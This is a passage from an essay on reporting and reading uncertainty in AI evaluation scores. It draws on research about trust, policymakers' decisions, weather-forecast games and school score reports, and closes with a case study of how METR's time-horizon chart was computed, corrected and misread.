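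Leaving out the interval would not prevent this, since critics could calculate it themselves and accuse the evaluator of hiding it. A warning may work better. Gustafson and Rice include two experiments on climate change in which reports of disagreement made scientists seem less certain. Warning people about misleading arguments in advance, called "inoculation", could remove this effect. The evaluator of the laboratory trial could write, "This trial was too small to show whether the model helps novices. It is not evidence that the model is safe."

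### The competitor without error bars

Suppose model A's developer publishes "84% (80.4% to 87.6%)" and a competitor publishes "83%" from a test of the same size. The competitor's number looks more certain, although its margin of error would be slightly larger, at 3.7 points. We can't predict how buyers would react from the main trust experiments, because each participant saw only one version of a message. A range that barely reduces trust when shown alone might reduce it more when shown beside a competitor's plain number.

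A developer who reports uncertainty may also reach fewer people. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) found that science messages spread less online when they express uncertainty. But Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which people relied more on someone else's estimate, for example of the calories in food, when it was given as a narrow range than as a single number or a wide range. A developer whose test is large enough to give a narrow margin of error could therefore gain from reporting it, but one with a small test probably could not.

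Developers don't have much reason to be the first to report uncertainty if readers reward whoever says least about it. Buyers and leaderboard operators can change this by requiring every developer to report a range. If they know the score and the number of questions, they can also add a rough range themselves, so that a developer gains nothing by leaving it out.

Independent evaluators do not sell the models they test, so they do not lose customers by reporting a wide range around a score. They also have a reason not to exaggerate their precision, because they need later tests to agree with theirs. In this respect they resemble the statistical offices in the experiments, so the finding that ranges do little harm to trust in the source probably applies better to them than to developers.

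Independent evaluators have interests too. They often need a developer's permission to test a model before release, which may make them reluctant to embarrass the developer. They also compete for funding and attention, and an alarming result with no caveats will probably attract more of both. An evaluator can help readers judge these pressures by stating who paid for the test and whether the developer could ask for changes before publication.

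## Who reads evaluation results and how they decide

A reader who trusts a score still has to decide what to do about it. Most of the experiments on ranges, error bars and trust used students or members of the public, who had no stake in the answer. Officials, company directors and procurement officers have to make a decision, usually with a limited budget, a deadline and a superior to answer to.

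### Advisers, stakes and outcomes

The table compares their usual circumstances, although individuals vary a lot.

| Reader | Decision | Help with statistics | How they find out if they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in an experiment | An answer on a questionnaire, or a choice in a game | None | In some games, straight after each choice |
| Government official | Whether a model needs more safeguards | Technical staff or a government institute | Rarely, since a disaster that does not happen proves little |
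| Board member | Whether to release a model | The company's own researchers | From incidents or lawsuits, perhaps years later |
| Buyer | Which model to pay for | A technical colleague, or the seller | From daily use, but only of the model they bought |
| Journalist | What the headline should be | An expert, if one answers the phone in time | From complaints and corrections |

Advisers can explain an interval to the decision-maker or leave it out. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) points out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on staff briefings. Some prefer to get their information this way. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) quotes a general in the US Army Corps of Engineers who told a meeting of atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information."

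Skill with numbers matters too, but weak number skills are not a good reason to withhold uncertainty from readers. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) ran three studies in which people made decisions using weather forecasts. People with better number skills generally made better decisions, whether or not the forecast included a probability. No group did substantially worse when a probability was included. The effects of age and education were inconsistent across the studies.

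An official who has to justify a purchase in writing may read the evaluation more carefully than a study volunteer would. But the official may also pick the model with the highest score because that choice is the easiest to defend, even when the test cannot reliably distinguish it from a cheaper model.

### Whether officials weigh precision

Vivalt and Coville studied 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. Participants estimated how much a programme, such as paying families to keep their children in school, would raise enrolment, using sliders to spread probability over the possible results. They then saw invented study results with a narrow interval, a wide one or none, and moved the sliders again.

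Statisticians have a rule for how far someone should move:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = old variance / (old variance + variance of the result)

Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points and a study finds 4. If the two figures are equally uncertain, k is 1/2 and the new estimate is 3. Doubling the study's standard error quadruples its variance, which lowers k to 1/5 and the new estimate to 2.4.

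Participants adjusted less than this to the width of the interval, but the evidence is shaky because the effect was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. Vivalt and Coville found somewhat stronger signs that people changed their expectations more in response to good news than to bad. They calculate that after six typical studies, someone with both habits would think a programme about 9% more effective than the evidence justified, with an interval 31% too narrow. Researchers were not significantly better than policymakers in either respect. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did but were surer of their initial expectations.

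Wide intervals did affect how people allocated money. In another part of the study, 308 participants divided real funds between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. The average share for cash payments was 36.4%, and participants who saw wide intervals around the results for cash payments gave that option 8.4 percentage points less. Raising the estimated benefit by one point increased the share by 7.1 points. People can apparently dislike a wide interval without using it properly to revise their beliefs. A buyer who sees an honestly reported wide interval from a small test might likewise mark the model down for the uncertainty but still remember its score as exact.

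American local officials paid even less attention to precision. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 officials pairs of invented programmes, with up to 15 facts about each, and asked which programme they would recommend. The table shows how much each change in the facts raised the chance of a recommendation.

| Change in the description | Increase (percentage points) |
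|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (not significant) |

Officials also rated the evidence for a programme as more credible when its effect was large, even though the study was otherwise the same. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. Readers of evaluations may well show it too. They could assume that a test on which a model scored 95% is better than one on which it scored 60%, when the first test might be easier or its questions might have leaked.

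Officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change than when they read it in percentage points. A developer that has cut harmful answers from 2% to 1% can expect a more favourable response to "50% fewer harmful answers" than to "one percentage point lower". Only 0.7% of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, so the exact figures may not hold for local government as a whole.

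Other officials do seem to care about sample size. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) found that Brazilian mayors and municipal officials would pay more to learn the results of larger studies. Nakajima (2021) found the same preference for larger studies among education officials in US states and districts, who also favoured studies from places like their own but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. These officials were choosing between studies, whereas Spohn and colleagues asked officials to choose between programmes, where a large effect could distract them from sample size. It might therefore help if procurement teams judged the quality of a test before seeing the scores, though none of these experiments tried that.

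### Sample sizes, side-by-side results and unit costs

Vivalt and Coville also tested whether sample sizes are easier to use than intervals. They recruited 877 people online, who could win a bonus for correctly guessing a programme's effect and could bid tokens for another study's result to help them guess. They described the precision of that result in different ways and compared people's bids with what someone using the information perfectly would have bid.

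| Description of precision | Average bid for the most precise result | Average bid for the least precise result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| 99% confidence interval | 24.0 | 18.5 |
| What a perfect user would bid | 39.8 | 4.9 |

When shown sample sizes, people distinguished better between precise and imprecise results, though still not nearly enough. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval from the same data, even though the two contain the same information. Perhaps they took the higher percentage as a sign of quality.

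Evaluators can easily remedy this by printing the number of questions next to the interval. That number must account for how closely related the questions are, since 400 closely related questions give a buyer much less information than 400 unrelated ones.

Officials may also not know what a difference in a result is worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked federal employees for the most they would pay for various invented programmes. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 people from 22 agencies took part. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the benefits lasted and whether they affected the final goal or only a step towards it.

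Doubling a programme's impact raised officials' valuation of it by only about 26%, and the public's by about 16%, whereas a valuation proportional to impact would have doubled. Some of this gap may reflect reasonable preferences, since an official may value launching a programme whatever its size. But much of it seems to come from the difficulty of the sums, because two simple aids narrowed it. Doubling the impact raised officials' valuation by about 50% when they saw two similar programmes side by side, and by about 44% when they saw the annual cost per person helped.

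Experience did not reliably predict which officials would be sensitive to impact. Toma and Bell found that officials with more experience of this kind of assessment were more sensitive, but the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a summary of the research, says that experience with evaluation made no difference. Among the public, people who were better with numbers were more sensitive.

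Toma and Bell varied the size of the impact but not its precision, so their aids may not help people use a margin of error. An evaluator could still try applying them to both the estimate and its margin of error. For an agency that expects a million queries a year, A's lead over B would become "about 30,000 more right answers a year, though the test result is consistent with anything from 8,000 fewer to 68,000 more". The agency can compare these figures directly with the difference in price.

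### A margin on a child's score

Schools have had to explain noisy test scores to non-specialists for much longer than AI developers have. *Why Schools Don't Report Uncertainty in Test Scores*, a post on a British education blog, quotes a primary school headteacher's message: "113 ± 5. I guess I'm supposed to know what that means." A phone call about averages and sampling error helped a little, but the headteacher mostly came away with the idea that test scores are a bit noisy.

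This headteacher was not unusual. *Comparing Graphical and Verbal Representations of Measurement Error In Test Score Reports* (Zwick, Zapata-Rivera and Hegarty, 2014) cites earlier research showing that many educators do not understand the terms and displays in score reports, and that measurement error is particularly hard for them. The study tested four versions of a score report on 148 teachers and, for comparison, 98 psychology students. The Center for Assessment's *Test Score Reports* warns that readers may not know what error bars mean, and criticises burying an obscure explanation in a footnote or a separate guide.

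The blog post argues that margins of error would make little difference even if everyone understood them. If Amira gets "69 ± 5" and Jack gets "65 ± 5", their parents will still conclude that Amira did better. This is an opinion, not a finding, but the arithmetic partly supports the parents' conclusion. The headteacher's "± 5" could be either a 95% margin or a standard error. If it is a 95% margin, the margin for the gap between the two children is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, and there is about an 87% chance that Amira really is ahead. If it is a standard error, the chance is about 71%.

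"Probably better" is therefore a fair summary of the two children's results, and would be for many pairs of models too. But a school that acts on it by putting Amira in the top set and Jack in the one below treats a probable difference as a definite one, and so does an agency that awards the whole contract to model A. According to the post, margins are still useful at that level because they can show a head of department whether a dip in results is larger than the usual noise.

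Teachers also have an advantage over buyers of AI. They see the child every week and can weigh a misleading score against everything else they know, whereas a procurement officer may have only the score.

### When protection is worth its cost

Uncertainty is most useful to readers who know what a mistake would cost them. Suppose a company can pay staff to check a chatbot's answers before customers see them. Checking an answer costs $1, and a harmful answer that reaches a customer costs $200 on average. If the probability of a harmful answer is p, leaving an answer unchecked costs 200 × p on average. In general, with C for the cost of protection and L for the loss it prevents, protection is worthwhile when

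p > C / L

Weather researchers call C / L the cost-loss ratio. Here it is 1/200, or 0.5%.

The company tries the chatbot on 300 of its customers' past queries and finds no harmful answers. The observed rate of 0% is below 0.5%, so the company would do nothing if it relied on that rate. But the 95% upper bound is 1%. At that rate, each $1 check would prevent $2 of losses, so the company would protect itself.

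Strictly, the formula should use neither zero, which is too optimistic after only 300 queries, nor 1%, which is close to the highest rate consistent with the result. If the company started by treating every rate as equally likely, its average estimate after the test would be 1 in 302, or 0.33%. An unchecked answer would then cost 66 cents on average, so doing nothing is slightly better. The true rate still has a 22% chance of being above 0.5%. If the company expects 100,000 answers, knowing the true rate would save it about $15,000 on average, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on more testing. A company that could not survive a run of harmful answers might sensibly use the upper bound anyway.

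The observed rate alone isn't enough for any of this reasoning. If one chatbot gives no harmful answers in 30 independent attempts and another gives none in 3,000, both have an observed rate of 0%. But the upper bound is 9.5% for the first and 0.1% for the second, and the company's ratio lies between them.

Which end of the interval around A's score of 84% matters depends on the decision. Suppose the score comes from a test of hacking skills, and the developer will add safeguards to any model that scores above a capability threshold of 86%. A's score is below the threshold, but the upper end of its interval, 87.6%, is above it. There is about a 14% chance that A's true score is over 86%, and probably more, because better tools or prompts might raise it. If the safeguards cost $1 million and releasing an over-threshold model without them would cost $20 million on average, they are worth adding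 when that chance is above 5%, the ratio of the two costs. The developer should add them, since 14% is above 5%.

Now suppose that the 84% comes from a test of customer service, and a government agency needs at least 82% for the model to pay for itself. The agency should worry about the lower end of the interval, 80.4%. There is again about a 14% chance of a bad outcome, this time that A's true score is below 82%. If a trial that would reveal this costs $20,000 and a failed contract would cost $100,000, the trial is worth buying only when the chance of failure is above 20%, so the agency can reasonably sign without it.

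A simpler rule, which many readers would be tempted to use, is to act whenever the relevant end of the 95% interval crosses the threshold. This applies a ratio of 2.5% to every decision, because the interval leaves out a 2.5% chance at each end. The rule would suit the developer but would make the agency pay for a trial it does not need. An evaluator who reports only "below the threshold" makes a similar choice for every reader, without knowing what acting or failing to act would mean for any of them.

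### Salting the roads

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used a game about icy roads to study whether people make better decisions when a forecast includes its uncertainty. In one version, described in LeClerc's dissertation, 304 students each managed a town's roads for 120 winter days. Each day they chose whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. They saw the actual temperature after each decision, and those who managed their budget well won a few real dollars.

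The cost-loss ratio was $1,000 / $6,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw a recommendation from a computer system. The table shows the results for the half of the students who began with the more accurate forecasts.

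| Forecast | Average daily cost above the best policy | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |

Students who saw a probability, in either form, wasted less salt and took fewer unwise risks. When the chance of freezing was below 17%, they salted on 16% of days, compared with 26% for the other students. When it was above 17%, they salted on 77% of days, compared with 70%. They also coped better when the forecasts became less accurate. A forecast of 35°F then meant a higher risk of frost than before, but the temperature alone could not show this. On days when salting was the right choice both before and after the change, students with probabilities salted more often after it, while the others salted less often.

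The computer system's recommendation applied the 17% rule, so a student who always obeyed it would have followed the best policy. Many ignored it, and the students who received it did not do significantly better as a group than those given only the temperature. According to Grounds, people made better decisions when they got the advice and the probability together. The general who wanted "decision-level information" may therefore need some of the data as well. A board that reads only "safe to release" cannot judge how close the decision was, and may trust the verdict less for that reason.

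Hardly any of the students worked out the rule themselves. Of the 155 who saw a probability, only two said they had compared the cost of salt with the penalty. Those who mentioned a cut-off put it at about 30% on average, which was much too risky. Probabilities still helped them, so readers of evaluations may also benefit from a range without knowing any decision theory. Giving readers the ratio might help further.

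For students who began with the less accurate forecasts, though, the format made no significant difference. They trusted the forecasts less and kept making worse decisions after the forecasts had improved. Buyers who have already been misled by a few benchmark scores could react the same way, so adding an interval to the next score may not help them.

### One decision and no feedback

The students made 120 decisions and learned the outcome of each, whereas a board decides only once whether to release a model and may never learn whether its caution was necessary.

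The cost-loss rule keeps costs down on average, over many decisions, because the savings from some gambles offset the losses from others. But someone who decides only once, and doesn't protect, loses either nothing or the full amount. If that loss would bankrupt the company or kill people, it makes sense to protect at a probability below C / L, or to count the loss as larger than its dollar value.

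It is also hard to tell good judgement from luck after a single decision. A board that releases a model despite a 10% chance of disaster will avoid disaster nine times out of ten and may feel vindicated. LeClerc avoided this problem by scoring students on the expected cost of each choice rather than on the money they had left. Companies and agencies could do something similar by writing down, before the outcome is known, the probability they believed and the costs they assumed.

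Feedback can also mislead people when the event is rare. LeClerc describes research in which people treated unlikely events as less likely after experiencing many trials than after reading the probability, perhaps especially when false alarms were common. If 0.5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, a company has about a 61% chance of seeing no harmful answers in its first 100, and its staff could easily conclude that the checks are a waste of money.

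Pooling experience would help with both problems. If each US federal agency on the shared evaluation platform recorded how its chosen model performed in use, the next agency to buy a model could look at outcomes as well as scores.

### What users of AI scores say, and what they understand

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few outside research thought a score was enough to act on. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project, but a software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

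If people mainly use scores to compare models, they need the interval for the difference between two models more than the interval for each one, especially when a score drops. Suppose an update leaves A as good as before, but the old and new versions give different results on 60 of the 400 questions. There is about an 8% chance that the new version will score at least 3 points lower by luck. A team that tests a dozen such updates should expect roughly one false alarm, and might discard a good model because of it.

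One policy staff member told Hardy and colleagues that policy requires knowing what a model can do in absolute terms, and that benchmarks only show which of two models is better. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. A narrower interval would not satisfy either of them, because they doubt whether the test measures the right thing.

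Many potential readers never look at the scores. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly PhD students. Five had barely heard of language model leaderboards. One did not know what the columns of benchmark results meant. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. Participants generally distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

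Eight people from one university's network cannot represent buyers, who often have to follow a formal process. But if specialists choose models by word of mouth, "A is probably a little better than B" will often reach the next person as "use A". Seven of the eight also wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs, and price is a good way to choose when a test cannot show which model is better.

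*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents a website for non-technical readers that grades 18 models, from F- to A+, on four kinds of risk named in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Users can switch from a model's average result to its worst case, which lowers the scores by 14 to 37 points. Of the 21 volunteers who explored the site and then rated their own understanding, 20 agreed that they knew what the scores represented, but only 10 agreed that they knew what the scores did not represent.

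Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that these are claims about understanding, and nobody checked them. People can sincerely misjudge how well they understand something. Correll and Gleicher's participants, for example, were more confident but less accurate without error bars. A visitor to the risk website could likewise feel sure that a B means the model is safe in most real conversations, which the tests cannot establish.

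None of these three studies asked people to interpret an interval around a score, but research on school reports offers a model for doing so. In *Evaluating Parent Comprehension of Measurement Error Information Presented in Score Reports*, Kannan, Zapata-Rivera and Bryant randomly assigned 196 parents to one of three reports, which differed in how much information they gave about measurement error, and then asked them about the student's performance.

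In an AI version, researchers could show procurement officers A's and B's results with no margin of error, with an interval, or with an interval and a sentence of explanation. They could then ask questions that have right answers, such as whether B could do better than A on a second test, whether the interval allows for leaked questions, and which model the officers would buy if B cost 20% less. The same method would suit the "nutrition labels" for AI that *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) proposes for parents, teachers and policymakers. Evidence from the risk website suggests that the hardest questions would be about what the label leaves out.

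## How METR's time-horizon chart was read

Few evaluation results have reached as many non-specialists as METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of task AI models can complete against their release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, and credit it with helping to build support for slowing AI development. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of it. METR has written at length about its method and the mistakes people make in reading the chart, so one can compare what it wrote with what readers said.

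### From attempts to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR calculates it in five steps:

1. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure.
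2. The model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the model's odds of success (its chance of passing divided by its chance of failing) are (h / t)^β. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model.
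4. When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%. So h is the 50% time horizon.
5. METR gets the interval from a bootstrap. A computer redraws the task families (groups of similar tasks), then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

In March 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Its figures imply that β was about 0.6, which gives these predictions:

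| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The curve slopes so gently that a small error in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. The horizon would be 8.6 hours if the true rate were 5 percentage points lower at every task length, and 16.8 hours if it were 5 points higher.

### Intervals near the end of the task set

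In January 2026, METR published a clarification by one of the original paper's main authors, who wrote that the error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction. The top of such an interval is about four times the bottom. For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to the chart in December 2025, and for two stronger models that followed, the ratio was larger:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top divided by bottom |
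|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6 |

METR's task set had begun to run short of tasks that were hard for the models. A model that passes most of the long tasks leaves few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50%. At the end of January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, which tightened the intervals for recent models. When it added Opus 4.6 three weeks later, there were again few failures on the long tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

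The proportionally narrower interval for Mythos Preview doesn't make it a better measurement. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, and resampling only reuses existing tasks, so anything the interval implies about 50-hour tasks is extrapolation. When METR added the model in May, it also put a notice on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. This notice about the quality of the evidence was more informative to readers here than the interval.

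### The March correction and other curves

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in step 3. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the data for a strong model come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through those points crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes in February to 11 hours 59 minutes.

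The episode led METR to test other choices it considered equally reasonable. Oddly, when METR replaced Opus 4.6's real results on tasks under 15 minutes with a perfect record, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on trivial tasks should be very rare under a logistic curve, so even a few flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

| Analysis of the same model | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
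|---|---|
| Published method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Other reasonable curves | down to about 8 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | about 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, allowing for those errors | about 5 h 20 min |

The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The adjustments for errors in the human times are rough, and METR could not rule out a reduction of 0% to 60%.

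METR concluded that reasonable choices generally keep estimates inside the published intervals. This holds for most of the table, though the last row is almost exactly at the lower limit of 5.3 hours. It holds less well for older models. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the same 228 tasks, some of their estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

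METR's alternatives mostly lower the horizon, but its figures are not necessarily too high. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and those failures suggest that some tasks take longer than it assumes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

### Whose hours, and which tasks

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human, as a gauge of its difficulty, not how long an AI can act on its own. METR's chart page and the January clarification both address this misreading first. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in a few hours. A manager who misread the chart this way might leave an agent unsupervised for 12 hours, believing METR had shown that it could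 work alone for that long.

The professionals METR timed are also less productive than many readers would assume. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors because they start without knowing the project. An employee who already knows the code might do the same work much faster, so "12 hours" overstates how much of that employee's time the model would save.

People have also stretched the result from software to work in general. Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts made this leap, although the original paper did not. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a right answer that a program can check. When METR applied the method elsewhere, horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer. If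 that ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would be 7 to 18 minutes on those tasks. METR's intervals don't account for differences between kinds of work.

### Half of what?

A 50% success rate could mean that a model can do half of all tasks of a given length, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

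This matters to anyone who plans to let a model retry failed tasks. If each attempt were a separate coin toss, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, the success rate could not rise much above two thirds, however many attempts it had, unless it could sometimes complete the tasks it always failed in testing. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across the 26 models they studied. A model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

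METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is more useful to readers who need reliable work. For Opus 4.6, it was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the headline figure. METR said in its January clarification that some tasks are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

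### Figures without their intervals

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, opens with the question of what it means to say that Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Including the 50% is careful, but the question omits the interval, which ran from under 2 hours to over 20. In the January clarification, the writer said he had no idea whether the same model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

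METR shares some responsibility. On its chart page, readers can select a model and see a fitted curve with a single horizon and, as METR notes there, no intervals. Writing the horizon as "4 hrs 49 mins" also suggests that it is precise to the minute. "About 5 hours, but possibly as little as 2 or as much as 20" would keep everything the evidence supports and be harder to quote without the range.

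Sometimes the least certain point attracted the most attention. On 20 February 2026, METR added Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart. They were still the newest models on it on 25 February, when Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood from "feverish to panicked". METR published its correction six days later.

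### "Twice as good"

The same Coast FM article attributed to METR the claim that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling referred to the length of the tasks. According to the January clarification, doubling the time horizon doesn't double the share of work a model can automate, partly because when a model fails less often, its failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

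Nguyen and Fithian raised a more basic objection after estimating how hard each task was for the models and comparing this with how long it took people. Longer tasks were steadily harder over most of the range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length added almost no difficulty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's logarithmic chart. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, which would leave "twice as good" without a clear meaning on any benchmark.

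### Why the trend is firmer than the points

METR's defenders can accept nearly all of this and still believe the chart. The January clarification says that the slope was always the important number, and errors in single points affect a slope much less when the points range from seconds to hours. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Thirty-five months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings, at 4.7 months per doubling. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be 5.5 months. At 66 hours, the top, it would be 3.5 months. Even with just two points, a twelvefold range in the model's horizon changes the doubling time by only two months.

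ErnestScribbler tested the effect of treating the human times in METR's data as uncertain instead of exact. The intervals for individual models widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth either. They calculated a general ability score for each model that uses the human times but isn't expressed in hours. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. The chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in hours are misleading.

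An error that grows with task length would be more damaging, because it would change the slope of the trend line. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, and one of METR's researchers pointed out that consistently misjudging those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked from the public data.

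Readers also need to know what period a doubling time covers, just as they need to know the reference class for a percentage. The January clarification gives a doubling time of 6 to 7 months for the long-run trend, while news reports in November gave about 4 months for the original chart. A difference of a few months has a large effect over a year, because a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows about 3-fold in that time and one that doubles every 4 months grows 8-fold.

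Projecting the line forward is riskier still. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' real work. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The projections convert scores on another index into hours, so they are not METR's measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that employees may give models some impossible tasks. But a gap this large is more likely to reflect messier work than a faulty curve, and an employer would notice it.

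### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of the chart under the title *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, followed by the words "and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks should help with the problem that made the spring figures unreliable, because strong models can fail at them. But errors in the human times may now matter more, because few people can be timed on work that takes weeks, and METR's earlier analysis found that only 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the truth.

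METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

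The coverage was more careful than in February about what kind of work the chart represents. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, mentioned the models' weakness on judgement in the headline and explained that the week is the time a human expert would need. The headline omits the success rate, so a reader could easily conclude that the models finish such tasks every time. Newsroom America's article gives neither the 50% success rate nor an uncertainty interval.

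### What the experiments predicted

Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, told MIT Technology Review that there were "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph" (quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson). Older risk-communication research anticipated some of these misreadings better than others.

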